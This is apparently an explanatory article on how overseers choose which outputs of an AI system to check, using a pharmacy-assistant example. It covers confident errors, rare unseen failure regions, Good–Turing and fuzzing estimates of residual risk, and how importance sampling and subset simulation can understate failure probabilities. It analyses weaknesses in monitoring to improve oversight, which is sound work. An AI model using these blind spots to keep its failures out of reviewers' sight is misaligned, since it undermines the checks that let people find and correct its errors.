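A pharmacist who divides the errors found by the number of checks also avoids the mistake in the urn model, because extra checks don't inflate an error *rate*. Neyman allocation uses rates too, so its main weakness is a pilot that finds no errors. The urn model also assumes that the true rates never change. If developers fix the errors that checks find in an AI system, the error rate in the heavily checked region will fall, and some checks will move elsewhere.

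The 2018 paper by Ensign and colleagues replaces the urn with an algorithm that assumes each officer can catch at most one incident per round. The police can't count the incidents they miss, but they can count the idle officers (those who catch nothing). Moving officers changes neither the total number of incidents nor the total number of officers, so each additional idle officer means one more missed incident. The deployment with the fewest idle officers therefore also has the fewest missed incidents. The algorithm uses this fact, and the paper proves that its average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed deployment, shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. But the algorithm counts every incident equally, so an overseer could meet this guarantee and still neglect C.

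### Confident mistakes

An overseer can also choose what to check without any record of past errors, by picking the cases where the AI is least confident. This misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues call these *unknown unknowns*, as opposed to *known unknowns*, which are errors made with low confidence.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much misplaced confidence can distort an allocation. For each of 19 question-answering systems that cite evidence, they used 250 human labels to estimate what share of the system's 1,000 answers the evidence supported. An automatic judge scored every answer, and they sorted the answers into ten strata by score. Proportional allocation gave each stratum 25 labels. The alternative gave more labels to strata where the judge's scores predicted more variation in the human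 verdicts.

The alternative lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%. In that best case, the five lowest-scoring strata contained no variation, so the labels were more useful elsewhere. In the worst case, the squared error rose by 71.7%. The judge scored the answers in the top stratum close to 1, implying that people would accept nearly all of them, and the allocation cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5. But people found that the evidence supported only 77% of its answers.

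Liu, Zou and colleagues then found that the error tended to rise when the judge's confidence had more influence on the allocation. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of the 27 configurations they tried, which included other datasets. Making them less extreme reduced the error in 20 of the 27 and usually brought the allocation closer to proportional.

A strict cut-off is riskier than an uneven allocation, because cases below it get no checks. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their predicted risk of error. The ranking was informative, since a panel of language models found major errors in 28.0% of the sampled translations in the highest-risk group and 4.6% in the next. But reviewing the riskiest 20% of translations would catch only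 an estimated 40% of the major errors. The other 60% would be in translations that nobody reviewed, because the lower-risk groups were so much larger.

#### Why uncertainty can miss the error

Apart from random noise, a model's expected squared error at a point has two parts. *Variance* measures how much predictions differ across plausible versions of the model, and *bias* measures how far their average is from the truth. We can estimate variance from these predictions alone, but not bias. *Understanding Uncertainty-based Active Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Rahmati, Fan and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing data by the model's uncertainty can be worse than choosing at random if the model is too simple to represent the truth.

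In one example, the true relationship is a smooth curve with a wave added to it. The model, a Bayesian polynomial regression, can only fit smooth curves, so it will be wrong about the wave however much data it gets. Its uncertainty at a point depends on where the earlier data points were and on an assumed level of noise, not on the observed results. A check could therefore reveal a huge error without raising the model's uncertainty in that area or leading to more checks there. When the truth was also a smooth curve of the same kind, choosing points by uncertainty beat choosing them at random. The method depends on the model already being roughly right, which is hard to verify in a region without checks.

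#### Searching for unknown unknowns

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues published what they believed to be the first algorithm for finding unknown unknowns. In one experiment, they trained a model to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The model could separate the two by colour alone, and it would then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

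The method first sorts the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence scores, then checks one item from every group. After that, it always checks the group with the highest sum of the average reward from past checks there and a bonus for having had few checks. A check earns one point if it finds an error, minus a charge for making the check. The bonus brings the search back to a group whose first check found nothing.

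Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on pictures, film-review sentences, subjective and objective statements, and Amazon reviews, allowing it to check 20% of the confident predictions. On the pictures, it scored higher than checking at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the pictures least like the training data. They also compared rules for choosing among the same groups. Theirs did best on three of the four datasets, and another rule did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

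These experiments suited the method. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the blind spots by removing whole kinds of example from the training data, so the errors were likely to cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method needs errors to cluster and features that can tell the clusters apart. Without both, no algorithm could do better than blind search. The reward also counts every error equally. If the dangerous replies in C formed a group of their own, the method would check at least one and would probably check more. If they were scattered across a large group of mostly correct replies, the group's low error rate would hide them.

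A decade later, Cenacchi and colleagues compared their rankings, which were based on signs of trouble, with established rankings. They counted how many of a classifier's confident errors a reviewer would find by checking the top 20% of each ranking. A random 20% would contain about a fifth of those errors.

| Dataset | Best established ranking | Best new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11% | 73% |
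| Bank Marketing | 21% | 74% |
| MiniBooNE | 31% | 67% |
| Magic Telescope | 8% | 22% |
| Nomao | 65% | 73% |
| Spambase | 47% | 44% |
| Phoneme | 51% | 33% |

On Adult and Magic Telescope, the best established ranking did worse than random checks. The new rankings did far better on the first three datasets, little better than random on Magic Telescope, and worse than the established ones on the last two, though Phoneme had too few confident errors for a reliable comparison. The last column also overstates the new rankings' performance, because it shows the best of several for each dataset.

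On five of the seven datasets, including the three with the largest gains, the best new ranking was trained on labelled examples of confident errors. It could detect similar errors in new data because someone had already found those examples. A pharmacist with no recorded errors in C would have no such examples to train it on. Some simpler rankings don't need training. One of these, based on how much a prediction shifts when the input changes slightly, did best on Nomao and Spambase but found only 12% of the confident errors on Adult.

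### Chasing a false best result

A region can also lose checks because a misleading result elsewhere attracts the search. Bravo-Abad (2026), in *CADAQUES*, calls this *incumbent capture*, where the incumbent is the best result so far. The study's task was to find the temperature at which a simulated magnet, the two-dimensional Ising model, responds most strongly to a magnetic field. Theory puts this temperature at about 2.27 for an infinitely large magnet, which gave Bravo-Abad a correct answer to compare with. Each query simulated a small magnet at one temperature between 1.5 and 3.5 and returned a noisy measurement, which occasionally showed a large false peak.

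Bravo-Abad compared three search methods, running each ten times. Each run had ten seconds of computing time, enough for 127 to 173 queries. The first method chose temperatures at random. The second searched around the best result so far in ever smaller steps. The third fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process, and chose the query with the largest expected improvement on the best result. A run failed if its final answer was off by more than 0.3.

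| Method | Median error | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.069 | 1 of 10 |
| Search around the best result | 0.425 | 5 of 10 |
| Gaussian process | 0.086 | 3 of 10 |

In the failed runs of the two concentrating methods, a false peak became the best result so far, and the methods then made more of their queries near it. These runs ended 0.6 to 0.77 away from the right answer. Random search also picked a false peak as its final answer once, but false peaks did not affect where it sampled next.

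With only ten runs per method, none of the differences between the methods was statistically significant. The experiment also covered only one problem with one variable, and its basic Gaussian process had no special safeguards against noise. Bravo-Abad concludes only that the concentrating methods showed no advantage over random search in this experiment. The individual runs are better evidence for the mechanism than the averages are for a ranking of the methods.

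In a second experiment with the same time limit, Bravo-Abad used half of each run for quick, rough queries across the whole temperature range and the other half for more accurate queries at temperatures within 0.25 of the best rough result. All ten runs ended within 0.1 of the right answer. When every query was accurate and made at a random temperature, there was time for only about 70 queries, and four of the ten runs failed. Using only rough queries at random temperatures worked almost as well as the two-stage search, with a largest error of 0.13. The two-stage search could still have gone wrong if the rough queries had produced a convincing false peak, because it made no more queries outside the range it had chosen.

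## How many checks does it take to find a region nobody has seen?

When a region has no recorded failures, past errors can't lead the pharmacist there, and a random check has to land in it by luck. If the region has mass p, one check misses it with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n

For small p this is close to e^(−np). After 1/p checks the region should have had one hit on average, but there is still a 37% chance that it has had none. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the overseer has to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05, which takes

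n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If the region has a mass of one in a million, this comes to about three million checks, which would take the pharmacist 25 years at 10,000 checks a month. Checking more replies each month helps only up to a point, because customers ask about this region only once a month on average. Even if the pharmacist reviewed all million replies in a month, there would be a 37% chance that nobody had asked about it.

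If the system fails only some of the time in the region, a check can land there without seeing a failure, so p has to be the region's mass times its failure rate. The dangerous pairing has a mass of one in 10,000 and the system gets half the replies there wrong, so p is one in 20,000. A month's 10,000 random checks would have a 61% chance of missing every such failure, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 60,000 checks.

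### What a clean record rules out

The same calculation shows how much an overseer can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose an overseer checks n = 10,000 random replies and finds none that are dangerous. If the probability of a dangerous reply were above 3/n, or 0.0003, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound, which they call the *rule of three*. For the pharmacy, the bound is 300 dangerous replies a month, six times the true figure of 50.

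The bound applies only to the mix of inputs that the checks came from. In the earlier example, when every error counted the same, Neyman allocation gave the stratum of questions about combinations 7 of the 10,000 checks. If all 7 replies were right, the 95% upper bound on that stratum's error rate would be 35%, whatever the other 9,993 checks found. This figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is better than 3/n for so few checks.

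### Several regions at once

Suppose an overseer wants to find two failure regions with masses q₁ and q₂, and Q is the mass of the two together. After k checks, the chance that at least one region is still unfound is

(1 − q₁)^k + (1 − q₂)^k − (1 − Q)^k

where the last term corrects for counting the cases in which both are unfound twice. Adding this up over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of checks needed to find both:

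1/q₁ + 1/q₂ − 1/Q

If the two regions don't overlap and have masses of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, finding both takes about 101,000 checks on average. The rarer region alone would take 100,000, so the more common one adds only about 1,000. Finding ten separate regions of one in 10,000 each would take about 29,000 checks, nearly three times as many as finding one. Overlap shortens the search because one check can then find two regions.

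*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* extends this formula to any number of overlapping regions. With M regions it has 2^M − 1 terms and requires the mass of every possible union. The paper also gives a simpler stopping rule, which needs only the mass q and a severity weight w, between 0 and 1, for each region. The expected weighted number of regions still unfound after k checks is

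Σ w(1 − q)^k

and the overseer stops when this falls below a chosen target. With the two regions above, full weight on both and a target of 0.1, that takes about 230,000 checks. If the rarer region had a weight of only 0.1, about 35,000 would do. An overseer who gives a rare region full weight because its failures are catastrophic has to pay for nearly the whole wait.

The rule works only for regions the overseer has already listed and whose masses are known. In the paper, a first stage produces the list by computing exact results at sampled settings of a system and fitting a simple curve through them. The researchers point out that someone who wants only one example of each failure could then search the listed regions directly, without random testing.

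Their experiments also involved large regions. They tested ten families of models, mostly of network protocols and distributed algorithms, against a total of 28 requirements. Even the hardest region to hit in each family had a mass of roughly a quarter or more, so 9 to 13 random tests reduced the expected number of undiscovered violations to 0.1. For a single region with a mass of one in a million, the same rule would require 2.3 million tests.

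The experiments show that each bound gets looser when many must hold at once. For 27 of the 28 requirements, 256 random tests found no violation outside the listed region. The rule of three would put the probability of such a violation below 1.2%. The researchers report a bound of 3.1% because they wanted 84 bounds to hold together with 97.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in 3/n to about 8.

### Waiting for the right question

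So far a check has settled whether the system failed. Human feedback is often less decisive, and then a single hit isn't enough. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a system that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Situations, or *contexts*, arrive at random from normal use, and a small share of them belong to a hard subset. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answers are better on that subset. Labels from other contexts reveal nothing about which world is the real one, and labels from the subset only lean one way or the other. Gaikwad proves that in at least one of the two worlds the learner's expected loss is no smaller than

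(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of contexts that arrive.
- α is the mass of the hard subset.
- γ is the average loss per context from acting as if the wrong world were the real one.
- κ is the information that one label from the subset gives about which world is real. It equals 4ε × atanh(2ε), where ε is how far the label's probability of favouring a given answer is from one half. For small ε, κ is about 8ε².

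Gaikwad calls n a budget of queries, but in the proof one context arrives in each of n rounds, and the learner can use everything it has seen so far to decide whether to ask a person about it. Choosing adaptively can't beat the bound, because on average only nα of the contexts belong to the subset. They can supply at most nακ units of information, and the chance of confusing the two worlds can't fall faster than exponentially in that amount.

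If a subset is as rare as the dangerous pairing, α is one in 10,000. If labels are right 60% of the time, ε is 0.1 and κ is about 0.081. With these values, the loss is still at least 23% of γ after 10,000 contexts. The bound doesn't fall to 1% of γ until about 400,000 contexts have arrived, about 40 of them from the subset. When labels are very reliable, κ is large and the bound is weak, so the chance of never meeting the subset, (1 − α)^n, gives a tighter bound.

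Gaikwad's definition of the labels has a problem. The labels lean towards the better answer in one world and towards the worse answer in the other. If there are only two answers and the worlds disagree about which is better, the labels would look identical in both worlds, and no number of labels would be enough to tell them apart. The lower bound would still be true, but Gaikwad's second result, about flags, needs labels that lean towards the better answer in both worlds.

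#### What a flag saves

Suppose a detector flags every context in the subset. The learner can then ask people only about flagged contexts and go with the majority of their labels. To bring the loss down to a target η, it needs

T = ln(γ/η) / (2ε²)

labels. With ε at 0.1 and a target of 1% of γ, T is about 230. But flagged contexts still arrive only once in 10,000, so collecting 230 labels takes T/α, or about 2.3 million contexts. That is more than two months of the pharmacy's questions. Without the flag, people would have to label all 2.3 million to get the same 230 useful labels. The flag saves an enormous amount of human work and none of the wait.

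A flag that catches only half of the subset doubles the wait. False alarms use up labels instead. If the flag also goes off for 1% of ordinary contexts, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real hit. In Gaikwad's model, the labels on those false alarms are random, with even odds, and add noise to the majority vote.

The bound doesn't apply to a tester who can construct inputs. A pharmacist who suspected the pairing could write 230 questions about it in a few days, no matter how rarely customers ask about it.

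Gaikwad's working paper supports its results only with mathematical arguments. It describes simulations with α between 0.01 and 0.1 but reports no measurements from them, and it has placeholders where the figures should be.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The formulas so far need the mass of the region, which nobody knows for a region nobody has seen. However, an overseer can estimate the *total* mass of everything unseen from the failures already found. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The overseer sorts the failures into types and counts the types seen exactly once, known as *singletons*. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next check will show a new type is

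f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of checks. This chance is the *discovery probability*.

To see why it works, imagine shuffling the checks into a random order. The last check shows something new only if its type appears nowhere else in the sample, that is, if it is a singleton. Every check is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is f₁/n. The next check should have almost the same chance of showing something new.

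Suppose the pharmacist's 10,000 random checks find 100 errors of 30 types, and 12 of those types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next check finds a new type of error is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the pharmacist should expect to find one after roughly another 830 checks. The rule of three can't give this figure because it applies only when the checks have found no errors.

The estimate is a total, and the pharmacist can't tell how it divides among the unseen types. It could consist entirely of harmless slips or include the dangerous pairing, whose failures have a probability of 0.005%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that the many published error bounds for such estimates also cover only the total.

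The estimate can also be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution of types, the estimate's average squared error after n checks is about 0.61/n. With 10,000 checks, the typical error can therefore be 0.8 percentage points, over six times the pharmacist's estimate. The error is usually much smaller when most checks show something familiar. But if every type seen so far has turned up at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though there may be types left to find.

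#### Discovery in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these ideas to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. Böhme borrowed the statistics from ecologists, who use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme treated each path that an input could take through the program as a species, and counted a path that crashed as a different species from the same path without a crash.

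Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images.

| Time | Inputs tested | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

No input caused a crash. A first crash would count as a new path, so Böhme treats the last column as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The limit is loose because most new paths are harmless. If the 124.8 million inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a limit about thirty times lower.

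These figures cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and failures that the test can recognise. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) discusses another objection, that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, and that no estimate would reveal what happens there. Böhme answers that the method makes no assumption about how rare a behaviour can be, and that typical programs don't look like this. This is a reasonable defence of the method's average performance, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who worries mainly about the exceptional branch.

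### When tests learn from earlier tests

The shuffling argument requires every check to come from the same distribution. AFL breaks this condition by design. As a *greybox* fuzzer, it keeps any input that reaches new code and alters the kept inputs to make later ones, whereas a *blackbox* fuzzer ignores what earlier inputs reached.

Files in many formats begin with a "magic number", a fixed sequence of bytes, and a program may reject any file without it. A random guess at a four-byte sequence is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program compares the bytes one at a time and the fuzzer can detect how far each input got, it needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in all. Before the fuzzer finds the full sequence, nearly every input repeats a known path, so singletons become scarce and the Good–Turing estimate falls. After that, inputs can reach a large part of the program that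 was previously blocked, and new paths become common.

Böhme's data contain a jump of this kind. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5% of the library's statements. The statistical forecast for the fifteen-minute mark was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Forecasts made after the first hour were much closer, most of them within a fraction of a percentage point.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. The chance of discovering a given error rises as the fuzzer learns, and estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when such an estimate reaches the allowed level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

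Later work has improved the estimates but hasn't fully solved the problem. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, first looked at blackbox fuzzing, where the usual error is to estimate too high rather than too low. Pieces of code tend to run together, so one unusual input can create hundreds of singletons. In their example, the 100th test enters a rarely used part of a program and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate becomes 10.2, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *tests* that contain at least one singleton. There are three in this example, so their estimate is 0.03.

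On eight real programs, the new estimate cut the typical error to about a fifth. On four programs with known bugs, the Good–Turing estimate overstated the chance of finding a bug by factors of roughly 120 to 3,600, while the new estimate overstated it by factors of about 40 to 350. For greybox fuzzing, one estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Lee and Böhme's estimator was typically too high by a factor of about 33, and the older method it refines was too high by a factor of about 70. Testers who rely on an estimate that is too high waste time, but if it is too low, they may stop while the risk is still large.

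A Good–Turing estimate describes the process currently generating the samples, as *NOVA* (2026) explains for AI systems that search for new discoveries. If the pharmacist sends nearly all the checks to questions about side effects because errors have appeared there before, the same types of error will keep coming back and f₁/n will fall. This drop shows that the pharmacist has nearly exhausted the errors about side effects, but it provides almost no information about combinations of medicines.

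#### Deciding when to stop

One proposed stopping rule for greybox fuzzing is to wait until the number of types seen once equals the number seen twice. From then on, the number of undiscovered types is supposed to be no larger than the number seen once, and adaptive bias is supposed to have mostly faded. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this on real programs and on artificial ones where the right answer is known. Their paper, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, is a registered report published before the experiments, so it contains no results.

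The existing proof assumes that all types are equally common, but a rare catastrophic region is much less common than other types. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types and another 1,000 that each turn up once in a billion checks. After about 2,000 checks, roughly 270 types will have appeared once and 270 twice, so the rule would give an estimate of at most 270 undiscovered types. About 1,135 would actually remain undiscovered, including all 1,000 of the very rare ones.

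Ecologists who label wildlife recordings and photographs also have to decide when to stop. They often have a model choose which items an expert should label next, and stop when the model's accuracy levels off. Kurinchi-Vendhan and Beery (2026), in *Finding Needles in the Haystack*, studied this approach on nine collections of animal sounds and camera-trap pictures. The hardest items to find belonged to rare classes but looked to the model like members of a common one, much like a failure region surrounded by correct answers. Experts could easily label these items once they saw them, so the hard part was finding them. Accuracy could level off when the model had learned only the well-sampled classes. Kurinchi-Vendhan and Beery therefore also check how fast new classes are still turning up before they stop, which led to fewer premature stops and better recovery of rare classes.

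### Ways to shorten the search

The estimate of 3/p checks assumes that the overseer draws inputs at random and learns nothing from a miss. Without those assumptions, the number can be far smaller. A fuzzer that can detect partial progress finds the magic number in about a thousand guesses instead of billions, and a tester who reads the file format's documentation needs one.

Subset simulation can reduce the number of checks needed when graded warning signs lead towards the failure. Suppose a one-in-a-million failure lies at the end of six stages, each reached one time in ten from the stage before. Working through the stages in turn, at 1,000 checks each, takes about 6,000 checks instead of three million. The method doesn't help with an isolated region, because no intermediate stages lead to it.

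The pharmacist can do something similar to reading the documentation by checking every possible pair of medicines. If the chain sells 200 medicines, there are 19,900 pairs. When the system gets half of its replies about a dangerous pair wrong, five questions about that pair have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. Asking five questions about every pair takes 99,500 checks, regardless of how often customers ask about them. For a pair that comes up once in a million questions, random checking would need about six million checks for a similar chance. For the original pairing, which comes up 100 times a month, random checking would need about 60,000, fewer than checking every pair.

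The pharmacist can use knowledge of medicine to shorten the list much further. If a reference book lists 300 pairs as dangerous, five questions about each would take 1,500 checks, well within a month's budget. But checking pairs won't reveal a failure that occurs only when a customer mentions three medicines. There are about 1.3 million sets of three, and five questions about each would take more than six million checks.

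## Why can a risk estimate look reliable when a failure region is missing?

A tester who suspects where failures lie can draw most of the samples there and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. This method, *importance sampling*, can reduce the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure. But if the tester leaves out a failure region, the estimate can be far too low while its reported margin of error stays small.

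Importance sampling has four steps:

1. Choose a *proposal distribution* that produces failures more often than normal use does.
2. Draw inputs from it and check each one.
3. Give each failure an *importance weight*, which is the input's probability in normal use divided by its probability under the proposal. Safe results count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of checks.

Suppose the pharmacist wants to know how often the system gives a wrong reply about the dangerous pairing. One question in 10,000 concerns the pairing, but the pharmacist devotes one check in ten to it. To correct for this, the pharmacist gives each failure a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. Of 1,000 checks, about 100 concern the pairing and about 50 of those find a wrong reply, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which is the true rate. Its typical error is about 14%. Random sampling would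 need about a million checks to be as accurate.

The weights make the estimate unbiased. Write p(x) for an input's probability in normal use, q(x) for its probability under the proposal and F for the set of failures. The average result of one check is

Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x), summed over the inputs x in F

The proposal cancels out and leaves the true failure probability, as long as the proposal gives every possible failure some chance of selection, however small. But "unbiased" describes the average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, and the tester draws only one.

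### Why each failure region needs its own share of the samples

A one-dimensional example makes the weights easy to follow. Let the input be a single number X with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The system fails when X is at least 4, which has a probability of about 0.0000317. A natural proposal is N(4, 1), the same curve moved to the edge of the failure region, so that half the samples are failures. The weight of a sample x is then

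exp(8 − 4x)

At x = 4 this weight is about 0.00034, and it gets smaller further out. No single failure can have a large weight, so the estimate is stable.

With several inputs, the counterpart of the 4 is a *dominating point*, the most probable failure in its part of the input space. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines it for normally distributed inputs, the simplest case. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, the point covers all the failures on the far side of a flat cut through it, at right angles to the line from the centre to the point. It covers them because a proposal centred on the point gives none of them a larger weight than it gives the point itself. The tester needs enough dominating points to cover every failure, and then divides the samples among proposals, one centred on each point.

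Arief and colleagues prove that with such a mixture, the number of samples needed grows no faster than a power of log(1/p), instead of in proportion to 1/p. Since log(1/p) is about 14 for a one-in-a-million failure and 21 for a one-in-a-billion failure, the number of samples rises slowly as failures become rarer. The proof assumes that the tester has found all the dominating points.

### An estimate 44 times too low

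A theorem in the same paper covers the case where the tester misses a failure region. Failures occur when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the tester draws every sample from N(γ, 1). The true relative variance of the estimate grows exponentially with γ, but unless the sample is enormous, the estimate almost always lands close to the probability of the first region alone. The relative variance that the tester calculates from the sample grows only about in proportion to γ, so the tester sees no sign of a problem.

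When γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system also fails if X is −3 or less. This second region has a probability of about 0.00135, which brings the total failure probability to about 0.00138. The table compares three ways to draw 10,000 samples.

| Samples drawn from | Where the estimate usually lands | Apparent typical error |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), normal use | around 0.00138 | 27% |
| N(4, 1) | 0.0000317 | 2.1% |
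| Half from N(4, 1), half from N(−3, 1) | 0.00138 | 2.7% |

The second estimate is about 44 times too low. Its 95% confidence interval, from about 0.0000304 to 0.0000330, is far below the true value. It also has the smallest apparent error of the three, so a tester who chose the method with the narrowest interval would choose the wrong one.

The estimate is still unbiased because any sample that reached the missed region would get a very large weight. A draw from N(4, 1) has a chance of about 1.3 in a trillion of falling at −3 or below, since −3 is seven standard deviations from the centre. The weight at −3 is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the average weight in the region is about a billion. One such sample among 10,000 would therefore add roughly 100,000 to the estimate, even though a probability can't exceed 1. This would happen in about one experiment in 78 million, and the rest would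 miss the region entirely. Averaged over all experiments, these rare, huge overestimates add exactly the missing 0.00135.

The margin of error fails for the same reason. A tester calculates it from the spread of the weights in the sample, and the enormous weights aren't in the sample. The estimate's true standard error is about 27, roughly 20,000 times the probability being estimated.

A larger sample doesn't help in practice, because the tester would need about 540 billion draws for an even chance of hitting the missed region. Until a draw lands there, more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Another common check uses the weights of all the samples, including safe ones, which should average 1. Here the average would usually be well below 1 even if X ≥ 4 were the only way to fail and the estimate were right, so a low average wouldn't show that a region is missing.

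### Searches that follow a safety score

In this example, a tester who knew about both regions would never have left out the more probable one. With a complicated system, the tester doesn't know where the regions are and has to search for them. Two widely used methods start near normal use and move the samples in stages towards worse outcomes, using a safety score that indicates how close each input came to failure.

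The *cross-entropy method* searches for a good proposal. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in normal use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and one sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing the failure probability, so the method approaches it step by step:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal.
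2. Keep those with the worst safety scores.
3. Adjust the proposal to fit them, using importance weights to correct for how they were drawn.
4. Repeat with a stricter cut-off until the samples reach actual failures, then estimate the probability by importance sampling.

The tester chooses the family of curves that the proposal comes from. A mixture of bell curves can give two distant regions separate shares of the samples, which a single bell curve can't do, but Gao and Karniadakis (2025) point out in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* that it is hard to know in advance how many curves to include. Even if the mixture is flexible enough, the method can fit it only to the samples that earlier stages kept.

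*Subset simulation* has no proposal to fit. It splits a small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

In a typical set-up, the tester draws 500 samples from normal use and keeps the 50 with the worst scores as *seeds*. The highest score among the seeds becomes the cut-off. Each seed starts a chain of ten samples, made by small random changes. The tester rejects any change that takes the score above the cut-off, and accepts others at rates that preserve the inputs' relative frequencies in normal use. The resulting 500 samples represent normal use restricted to scores below the cut-off. The tester then keeps the worst 50 of these and repeats the process. Each stage multiplies the risk estimate by one tenth.

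A failure region stays in the search only if some sample on the way to it is among the worst tenth at every stage. If no seed leads to the region, the chains are unlikely to reach it later, and the method has no step for going back to search for it.

### When the early scores mislead

The simplest difficulty is an isolated failure region, in which case the scores don't guide the search towards it. Vořechovský includes a test function known as the "Black Swan", which has two normally distributed inputs and fails only when the first exceeds 2 and the second exceeds 5. The probability of this is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, so random sampling would need about 460 million checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

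Au and Wang's textbook on subset simulation also has a black-swan example. Breitung finds that its samples move in the right direction but may not spread widely enough to reach the failure region. Au and Wang suggest looking for a sudden bend in the curve of estimated probabilities from stage to stage. Breitung replies that the samples in his own examples move in the wrong direction, and that, as far as he knows, such problems generally can't be detected from these curves.

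One of these examples fails when the first input reaches 4 or the second reaches 5. Failure through the first input is about 110 times as probable as failure through the second. Each input has a safety score that reaches zero at that input's failure threshold, and the system's score is the lower of the two.

| Input value | Score from the first input | Score from the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
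| 2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 (failure) | 0.1 |
| 5 | below 0 | 0 (failure) |

The second input's score falls quickly at first and then slowly, and the first input's does the reverse. By the second stage of subset simulation, a sample needs a score of about 0.27 or lower to become a seed. Samples that reach this threshold through the second input's score are about 100 times as common as those that reach it through the first's. With 500 samples per stage, a run would average only about half a seed on the first input's side, where failure is more probable, so many runs would have none there.

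Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran the method on this function 100 times. In 77 runs, no sample reached the area that contributes most to the failure probability. The true probability, from 100 million random samples, was about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The average over all 100 runs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which looks reasonable, but as with N(4, 1), most individual results were badly wrong. Those 77 estimates were far too low and the other 23 tended to be too high, so hardly any were close to the average. If the low estimates contributed almost nothing to the average, the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times the true probability.

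Averaging several runs would help here, but there would still be about a 27% chance that five independent runs all miss the area. Vořechovský adds that repeated runs may not help if each starts from the same place and keeps no record of earlier results.

The estimate can also depend on how an engineer writes the score. Subset simulation gave an estimate about 110 times too low for Breitung's system with the nearly flat safety score. When Breitung scored the same system by distance to each limit, exactly the same inputs failed, but the method gave the right answer.

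Another of Breitung's examples has four equally probable failure regions, one in each corner of the input space. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four only nine times. It found three in 29 runs, two in 11 and just one in the remaining run. Breitung warns that missing regions might lead to underestimates. In this symmetrical case, the same share of samples survives each stage in every corner, so the estimate, which is the product of those shares, can still be right. But an engineer who fixed only the failures that the search found would usually leave at least one region untouched.

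The usual error figures do little to reveal a missing failure region. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a simple textbook example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, so an interval based on their mean and standard deviation would not be meaningful. He recommends using subset simulation only when an independent method can verify the result.

### Repairs and their costs

Several repairs are designed to keep neglected regions in the search. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's *branching* version divides the input space during the search. It checks the midpoint between pairs of samples. If the midpoint is safer than both samples, they probably lie in separate unsafe areas. The method groups the samples accordingly and starts a new search in each group, with its own seeds, so a moderately bad area is compared only with its own surroundings, not with the worst area found anywhere.

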